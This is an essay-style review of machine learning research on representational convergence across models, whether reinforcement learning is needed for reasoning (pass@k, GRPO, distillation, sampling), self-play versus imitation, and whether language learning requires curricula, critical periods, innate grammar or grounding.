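The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins give a reason to expect this. Under their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. Many networks can tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer can recognise thousands of kinds of object in any position and light. So if a brain and an artificial network both do the hard task well, they are more likely to do it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins use this argument to defend artificial networks as models of the brain.

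Part of the principle is logic, since adding a demand to a task can never add solutions. But a smaller set of solutions isn't always a more similar one. The equation x<sup>2</sup> = 100 has only two solutions, 10 and −10, and they are further apart than many pairs of numbers it excludes. Researchers have to measure whether the few networks that can do a hard task resemble each other.

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they took captioned pictures and found the ten pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to each one, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language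 models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. With a thousand pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether 0.16 showed weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2025, though only for text. Many systems turn a passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each system has its own format. The researchers trained a network to translate one system's lists into another's without showing it the same passage in both formats. The translations were often close to the lists that the second system would have produced. This could hardly work unless the two formats had a similar structure. But these systems had all learned from human text with broadly similar methods, which may explain the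 similarity.

In 2026 Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the extra similarity is meaningless. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. The similarity in which items are close neighbours remained, including between vision and language models. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that different models tend to represent the same things as alike. Two models may both represent a robin as similar to a sparrow but compute that similarity differently.

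### Predicting orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the underlying laws. They trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's laws explain such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on a planet, and then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The formula was meaningless and nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when the model made predictions for a different set of solar systems. They concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb that worked for its original task.

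Further training is an indirect test because it measures what the model can easily learn next, so it might have missed knowledge stored in a form that doesn't help with that learning. But the result is good evidence that predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newtonian mechanics. This was predictable, since Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

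The result doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an accurate predictor of the next state, and the orbit model is a good predictor. Their definition doesn't require the predictor to be simple or to contain the laws a physicist would write down. The orbit model also chose no actions and made only one kind of prediction. An agent that had to steer spacecraft to many different destinations among the planets would also need to predict the effects of its own engines. Newton's laws might be the most efficient way for it to do this, or it might just learn more rules of thumb.

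## Does advanced reasoning require reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's o3 and similar systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they learned to do this well through reinforcement learning. Many people have concluded that advanced reasoning requires this kind of training. That is a claim about the training regime, so any model that reasons equally well without reinforcement learning would refute it, whatever its architecture.

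### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of the model's answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times, perhaps eight, and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

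The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training famous in January 2025 with its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers applied it to a base model without first training the model on worked examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work.

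R1-Zero shows that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is sufficient for this level of reasoning. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, or how much of the ability came from it. The base model might already have been able to reason this way but rarely did. DeepSeek also trained R1 by imitation, because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. It first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Between two later rounds of reinforcement learning, it trained R1 to imitate about 800,000 selected samples.

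The claim that reasoning requires reinforcement learning could mean that a model trained without it can't solve hard problems at all, can't solve them reliably, or can't go beyond what its base model could already do. These three claims need different evidence.

### What repeated attempts measure

A model's pass@k on a problem is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

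pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is about 92%. Researchers average these scores over all the problems in a test. A high pass@1 shows that a model is reliable, while a high pass@128 with a low pass@1 shows that it can find solutions but usually doesn't on a single attempt.

A large k can also make a model look much more able than it is. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. Picking one of these numbers at random each time would give a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Even when the reasoning is sound, 128 attempts are of limited use to someone who can't tell which one is right.

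There is also no natural limit on how many attempts to allow. A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. The claim that the base model could already do something is therefore informative only if the number of attempts is feasible in practice.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version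 when each had 128 attempts per problem.

An example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6% and its average pass@128 is 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@128 falls to 50%. GRPO can easily neglect the harder problem, because a model with a 2% success rate gets all eight attempts wrong 85% of the time.

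Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had solved 25 of these hardest problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results also suggest that the models weren't just guessing, because it's almost impossible to pass a full set of software tests that way.

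*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO made a model lose 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, but gain 5.4% that the base model had not solved. The claim that trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and can't exceed it therefore goes a little too far. Some of those gains may be luck, though, since a model can fail a problem in one batch of attempts and solve it in the next.

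Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29. But these problems were not very hard for it, since it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. It had failed them at first because its decoding always took the most likely next token, which gave it only one chance at each problem.

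In another small model, much of the early improvement was in formatting. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the share that were also correct rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

Length limits can have a similar effect. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they had started from, giving each eight attempts at every problem. When the limit on an answer's length was tight, 82% of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished within it. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times never added more than 2.1 percentage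 points to accuracy. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and five held up under further attempts and a reading of the solutions.

The starting models in Yang's study could already write long chains of reasoning, and many had learned to do so by imitating R1. The study therefore measures what more reinforcement learning adds to a model that already reasons well. Yue and colleagues' mathematics results are more relevant to whether reinforcement learning is needed at all, because the researchers started from base models. One of these was Llama 3.1, which Meta released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it can't have learned to reason by imitating OpenAI's reasoning models.

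A model can often find a solution to problems of this kind without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mostly makes it find the solution more often. This makes a large practical difference, because someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't want to check 128 answers.

### Sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, there may be other ways to do the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the base model's parameters alone and change how they draw answers from it. If the model gives a whole answer x the probability p(x), they aim to draw it with a probability proportional to

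p(x)<sup>α</sup>, with α greater than 1.

This favours answers that were already likely. An answer twice as likely as another under p becomes 16 times as likely when α = 4.

Engineers often do something similar to each token separately, by lowering a setting called the temperature, but the results can be very different. Suppose a model can begin with A, which leads to one possible answer with a probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to three possible answers with a probability of 20% each. Sharpening each token with α = 4 gives A a probability of only 16%, because B is the more likely beginning. Sharpening whole answers gives A 84%, because A leads to the most likely answer. Sharpening whole answers is useful in reasoning, where a step can look promising but leave the model with no convincing way to continue.

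Nobody can calculate the sharpened probabilities exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du instead start with an ordinary answer, pick a random position and have the model rewrite everything after it. Their program accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable answers, then repeats these steps. The method needs no correct answers to learn from and no program to check the model's answers. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and sometimes beat it on programming and other tasks outside GRPO's training.

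Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got much weaker results with this method. It raised the accuracy of three base models on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points, but reinforcement learning raised it about 8 to 12 points more. On AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain. More of its answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. The two studies used different models, and this one tested only one configuration with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so the method may work better in other conditions. But these results make it hard to claim that sharpening can generally replace reinforcement learning.

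Zhang, Lu and colleagues also let the base model write the answer, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Substituting about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's advantage on AIME. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. However, rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's rechecking, made the base model worse. Training had evidently taught the model which word to choose in a particular place, which a simple rule couldn't do.

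With 256 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. These scores count any correct final answer, even a lucky one, and the base model had more chances to be right by luck because its answers varied more. The difference in ability may therefore be larger than the difference in scores.

### When training adds something new

Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that such comparisons had stopped the training too soon. Their method, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests pass@k at large k still fell. Yang later tested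 a second version of ProRL on physics, where its whole gain came from finishing its answers within the length limit. That doesn't contradict the puzzle results, but it shows they don't carry over to every subject.

Because it is hard to know what a released model learned in pretraining, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own small models for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from artificial arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On stories within this range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on the harder stories by as much as 42%. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain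 the gain.

Training on problems that were far too hard didn't have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability at the "edge of competence", where a model fails most of the time but not always. They also found that reinforcement learning could extend a skill to stories about a new subject only if the model had seen a little of that subject in pretraining. One per cent of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1 per cent was not.

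This result blurs the line between improving reliability and creating an ability. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, 12% of attempts succeed. The model could already do every step, but before training it almost never solved the whole problem, and now it often does. Someone could describe this training as sharpening or as creating a new ability, depending on whether they looked at the steps or the whole problem.

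*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether knowing the steps is enough. Qu taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. She then trained the models with GRPO on problems that combined the operations. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

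| Training before reinforcement | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| The same, plus 100 examples of combinations | 6.4% and 45.2% | 18.0% and 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 examples of combinations | 75.1% and 98.8% | 89.3% and 100% |

The model could carry out both operations almost perfectly, but without examples of combining them it never produced a correct solution, so there was nothing to reinforce. Another model, Gemma, also failed every test problem before reinforcement learning, but training raised its pass@64 to 50%. Qu found in Gemma's records that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for learning to start.

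Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to solve problems it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts, but it usually needs a few successes to start from. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve while making it forget easier ones. These losses can offset the gains in a total score, so the overall effect can look small even when the model has gained new abilities.

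Most of these experiments used small models and much less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use. Those companies rarely release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison on those systems. Longer training, on problems that get harder as the model improves, may add far more than these studies found.

### Learning to reason by imitation

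Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for going beyond the base model, because imitation can do it too. In distillation, a student model learns by next-token prediction from the answers of a more capable teacher. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's written reasoning. It scored well above its base model at every k they tried, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning fell below the base model at large k.

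DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1 instead. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that imitation can work with few examples. They trained another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from about 27% to as much as 57%.

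Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe a possible reason for the difference. They review evidence that training on worked solutions gives a model new ways of approaching a problem, while reinforcement learning concentrates the model on fewer approaches. One study they cite found that distillation produced many new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced far fewer. A model trained on worked solutions can copy a step it would never have tried, but a model that learns only from its own attempts must first produce the step by chance.

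These students are counterexamples to the claim that a model must itself undergo reinforcement learning to reason well. But they learned from R1, which learned to reason with the help of reinforcement learning, so a defender of the requirement can say that reinforcement learning is still necessary somewhere in a model's history. The same difficulty can arise with base models. Qwen3's developers say they used earlier Qwen models, including one specialised in mathematics, to write part of its pretraining text, and some versions of those earlier models had been through reinforcement learning.

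Refuting this broader claim requires good reasoning examples that no reinforcement-trained model produced. Qu's experiment used such examples on a small scale. Ordinary supervised training on 300 examples of combined operations, with solutions that a simple program could generate, raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 0% to 89.3% before any reinforcement learning. People could in principle write such examples for harder subjects, although it would be slow and expensive. Researchers could also collect answers with Karan and Du's sampling method and train the base model to imitate them.

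A cheaper way to get examples of reasoning is to have the model write them. In a 2022 method called STaR, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model attempt problems, then trained it to imitate the attempts that reached the right answer. Although the model learns by imitation, the examples are selected for success, and many researchers would call the whole procedure a simple form of reinforcement learning. If it counts, then "reasoning requires reinforcement learning" means little more than that a model needs some way to distinguish good reasoning from bad. That claim is much more plausible, but it isn't about a particular training method.

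### Does surpassing people require experience?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. New theorems and scientific discoveries aren't in existing human data, and a system that imitates human thinking may also repeat its mistakes. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions.

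Their best example is the game of Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict moves from a large collection of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

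DeepMind's researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Superhuman Go therefore does not require human game records, and copying them was the worse method in this comparison.

But AlphaGo Zero can't show that experience is necessary, because the experiment removed the human games and kept the self-play. To test that, someone would have to remove the self-play and find out whether any other method could reach the same level.

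IBM's Deep Blue is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. It beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that engineers and chess experts had designed. It had not taught itself by playing millions of games. Counting its search as imagined experience, as a defender of the claim might, would make "experience" cover almost any calculation about what might happen next.

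A model trained only by imitation can also outperform the people it imitates. In the 2024 study *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When it chose its most probable moves, it played at a level of about 1,500. Different weak players make different mistakes, so the most common choice in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. This works only when some player in the data already knows the right move, and 1,500 is far below a master's level.

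Go and chess are also unusual because the rules contain all the information a player needs. A computer with unlimited power could work out perfect play from them without playing a game, so self-play is only a way to play well with limited computing power. In medicine, by contrast, nobody can deduce from existing text whether a new drug will have an unexpected side effect, so someone has to try it. Silver and Sutton are right that discoveries of this kind require new information from the world. But the machine doesn't have to collect it through its own trial and error. A scientist could run the trial and give the results to a model whose parameters no longer change.

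## Does learning require a particular order, a body or a childhood?

Children learn language while growing up, from a limited amount of speech, in a world they can see and touch. Researchers have argued that each of these circumstances is necessary for learning language, and some have drawn conclusions about machines. These arguments often confuse what humans need, what every possible machine needs, and what makes learning faster or more efficient. A lesson plan that halves the resources needed for learning isn't necessary if twice the resources are available, and something that every child needs may be useless to a machine.

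### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language of about two dozen words. The language had relative clauses, as in "The boys who the girl chases see the dog". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network must retain the information that "boys" is plural through the clause "who the girl chases".

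When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes matched a verb to a distant subject correctly but got a nearby pair wrong, as in "the girl chase". He saw the same failure with several architectures, starting points and training settings. The network succeeded when he divided the training into five phases, which he did in two ways. In one, he gradually added sentences with relative clauses. In the other, he used the full language throughout but erased the network's memory, every few words at first and then less often.

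| Phase | Growing input: simple and complex sentences | Growing memory: words between erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 and 0 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 7,500 and 2,500 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 2,500 and 7,500 | 6–7 |
| 5 | 0 and 10,000 | No erasing |

Elman thought the growing memory was more realistic, because children hear complex sentences from the beginning but their memory improves with age. He suggested that such limits may be "a necessary prerequisite" for mastering some complex subjects. He also noted that networks learn certain other problems only if they see all the data at once.

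Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, got a different result using the same kind of network and a very similar grammar. Their networks learned well from text in which 75% of the sentences were complex from the start. Rohde and Plaut created six versions of the language and trained 20 networks on each version in each order. Starting with simple sentences didn't produce better results in any version.

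Part of the difference was that Rohde and Plaut's sentences made more sense. In most versions of their language, some verbs could go only with certain nouns. Only dogs could bark, for example, so a clause such as "who barks" helped the network retain which noun came before it. The advantage of starting with the full mixture grew as more clauses followed these restrictions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because starting with the full mixture also worked better in the version without them.

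The training settings seem to have mattered more. Elman's network started with connection weights between −0.001 and 0.001. Rohde and Plaut used starting weights between −1 and 1, made smaller adjustments at each step and measured error differently. When they used settings like Elman's, the squared error was 0.088 for networks that started with the full mixture and 0.107 for those that started small. With their own settings it was 0.0042, about twenty times lower. Elman's settings therefore made the language much harder to learn. But even with those settings, Rohde and Plaut did not find the advantage he had reported for starting small, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

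Rohde and Plaut found that starting small helped in only one case, when every sentence was complex and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even whether a verb was singular or plural. The words in between therefore didn't help the network remember the earlier ones. Rohde and Plaut consider this unlike natural language. They argue that recurrent networks usually learn short-range patterns before longer ones anyway. Simplified sentences can do harm by encouraging a network to develop representations that it later has to rebuild.

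In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) report that limited memory wasn't necessary either, and that both restrictions hindered learning more as the language became more like English. Their results refute the claim that a recurrent network must start small to learn this kind of grammar. As with BYOL and batch normalisation, a supposed requirement proved unnecessary when researchers changed the settings. Children might still benefit from starting small, since they differ from these networks in many ways.

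### Curricula in the BabyLM challenge

Even if learning doesn't require a particular order, a curriculum could still reduce the data a learner needs. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and models. The standard training text includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles.

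In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, 13 teams tried curricula, which usually put easier material first. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, although one curriculum model did well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach, but that the best entries changed the architecture or training objective instead. One of the winners was a masked diffusion model.

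No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the strongest of the organisers' baselines, which were versions of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT. GPT-BERT's training is itself mildly ordered. The model is trained on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of training, then 256 and finally 512, much as Elman gradually lengthened his network's memory. Shorter passages also save computation, so the schedule's success doesn't show that the order helps the model learn.

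*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate competition with 18 teams, in which a compact model trained with a curriculum was among the top submissions. Testing whether the curriculum caused the model's high ranking would require training the same model on the same text in random order. Results from the fourth round of the main BabyLM challenge are not yet available. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) schedules that round's workshop for 24–29 October 2026.

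The kind of text a model learns from can also matter. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that training on speech to children improved models' judgements of grammar when they learned only one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks that depend on meaning.

### Do language models have critical periods?

People who start a second language after childhood usually find it harder to learn and end up less proficient. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language entirely, but children can. One study found that Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Researchers call these critical period effects. Some attribute them to inborn changes in the maturing brain, and others to learning itself, because a network that has learned one language well may become difficult to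 change.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether learning alone explains why people who start a second language late usually learn it less well but keep their first. They trained models from scratch on pairs of languages, such as German and English. Some models alternated between the two from the start, like a bilingual child. Others finished the first language before starting the second, like someone who emigrates. Both groups received the same amount of text in each language. Unlike people, the models that started the second language late learned it as well as the others or better, but forgot the first when they stopped training on it.

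The researchers could produce a critical period by making the models harder to change. After the first language, they trained some models to minimise

error on the second language + (λ/2) × the sum of F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>.

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the current value of a parameter, θ<sub>i</sub>* is its value at the end of training on the first language, and F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the model's performance in the first language depends on it. The strength of the penalty is set by λ. The penalty made the second language harder for the models to learn and helped them remember the first, so both effects seen in humans appeared together.

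A successful statistical learner therefore doesn't have to develop a critical period. Constantinescu and colleagues say this is only weak evidence that the human critical period is inborn, since people differ from language models in many other ways. They also cite strong evidence that humans have a critical period for learning a first language, which comes from deaf people who were first exposed to one late. So humans may need exposure to language in childhood, but these models could start learning a new language at any stage of training.

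### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky and many other linguists argue that children need inborn knowledge because the speech they hear is too poor a guide to grammar. Their best-known example concerns questions. English speakers turn "The boy is happy" into "Is the boy happy?" by moving "is" to the front. A child could explain this by a rule that moves the first "is", or by one that moves the "is" of the main clause. These rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling is happy". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", while moving the main one produces the correct "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" The argument runs as follows:

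1. Children reliably learn the rule about the main clause.
2. They hear few or no sentences that would rule out the simpler rule about word order.
3. A learner without a suitable built-in preference would not reliably choose the correct rule from such evidence.
4. So children have such a preference.

A learner may get more information from the same speech by noticing what is missing. Regier and Gahl (2004) make this reply to a similar argument about the word "one". Suppose someone mentions a red bottle and then asks for "another one", which could mean any bottle or only a red one. If it meant any bottle and half the bottles were red, the chance of ten such requests all picking out red bottles would be (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. A learner who hears ten requests that all pick out red bottles can therefore conclude, without an inborn rule, that "one" probably means "red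 bottle". Regier and Gahl showed that a simple statistical learner can acquire the disputed knowledge this way.

Large language models form questions like the one about the smiling boy correctly, though their engineers give them no rules of grammar. This refutes the claim that every machine needs built-in grammar to learn such rules. It is little evidence about the third step of the argument, which concerns the speech that children hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) notes that current models typically train on trillions of words. The 15 trillion tokens used for LLaMA3 8B are roughly 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by puberty. That much text can contain thousands of examples of a rare kind of sentence.

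### What models learn from 10 or 100 million words

The BabyLM models provide a fairer comparison. One of their tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 round had also learned a variety of constructions, which are patterns with a meaning of their own, such as "the bigger, the better".

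The best GPT-BERT baseline averaged 57.3 across the challenge's language tasks after training on 10 million words, and 63.0 after training on 100 million, though the second model was also about four times as large. But all these models fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. Another study in the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at recognising when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. They also hadn't robustly acquired in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads appear only after training on at least 2.5 billion tokens.

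A network can also have a good average score and still fail on the sentences that matter most to the argument. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech to children. The networks learned to predict this speech well, but the questions they formed were more consistent with moving the first "is" than with the correct rule. This supports the third step of the argument as it applies to ordinary networks that learn from text alone.

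Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found similar failures in networks trained on about as much text as a child hears, which did not adequately learn sentences with more than one gap. English speakers accept "the book that Mary bought and Sue read" but not "the book that Mary bought and Sue read a newspaper", because "the book" has to fill a gap after each verb. Lan and colleagues were replying to researchers who had argued that networks learn enough about gaps to undermine the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. One network improved considerably when the team added artificial examples to its training text, which suggests that it could have learned the rule but lacked the evidence.

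This result is stronger than an ordinary negative result because it identifies something that would fix the failure. But as Warstadt and Bowman warned about such failures, it doesn't show that the children's advantage is inborn grammar. A network with a different design might also learn the same rule from less text.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that the successes of language models don't count against inborn knowledge in humans. His reasons are that the largest models need far more data than children do, and that networks can learn languages that people can't. In a 2020 study, Jeff Mitchell and Bowers found that recurrent networks learned to match verbs to singular or plural nouns even when the words in sentences were rearranged into orders that no natural language uses. Julie Kallini and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of GPT-2 learned such "impossible" languages less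 well than English, though for some the difference was small.

If Bowers is right, people have built-in preferences that make human languages easy for them to learn and other languages hard. A machine without those preferences could compensate with more data. Engineers may still want to build some in, because a model limited to fewer possible grammars might need less text.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

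Even if a machine can learn grammar from text, it might not be able to learn what the words mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and replies to one of them in the other's place.

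The octopus might keep up small talk for a long time. But one day a bear chases the islander, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think the octopus wouldn't know what to say, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it reads, because it is given only one side of that relation.

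One reply is that text carries information about the world. People write more about umbrellas when it rains, and they often state facts directly. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues studied whether a learner could use statements in a text, such as a line of code asserting that two expressions are equal, to work out which expressions in a formal language mean the same thing. They proved that it could if each expression has the same value in every context. But in some languages where the value depends on context, no program can do this in general. Text can therefore be enough to recover some relations of meaning, though the proof doesn't show which kind of language English resembles more.

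Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question the definition. They argue that much of a word's meaning is how it relates to other words and ideas, and that text can reveal these relations. Someone can know a good deal about what "neutrino" means without having detected one. Bender and Koller could answer that a physicist somewhere must have detected one, and that a person who learns the word from a book already knows what many other words refer to.

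The prediction about the bear has held up less well. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear and got useless replies, but later language models give sensible advice. These models aren't quite a counterexample to the story, because they have read many accounts of bears and the octopus had read only two people's messages. They do show that a machine can respond usefully to an emergency without having seen one. Anyone who still denies that such a machine understands the word "bear" needs to say what understanding would add to its responses, or define understanding as requiring contact with the world.

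### What text teaches about colour and space

Researchers can measure how much of the sensory world a model recovers from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and found that the two partly matched, especially for warm colours. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear calculation could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model, as it processed the place's name.

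These results concern relations between words, which a model could learn without learning what the words refer to. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could learn that too. They described a small grid in text, gave GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" meant in it, and asked about related words such as "right". GPT-3 often answered correctly for words that the examples didn't cover, and it did something similar with colours and their numerical codes, but smaller models struggled. Their results suggest that a large text-only model may need only a few examples to connect a whole family of words to a new kind of data, although the grids and colours were still presented as text.

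Text seems to be a poorer guide to touch and movement. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models were closest to people on qualities that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They were less similar on sensory qualities and least similar on how much a word involves body movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. So sensory data can help a model match human concepts, though these models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways.

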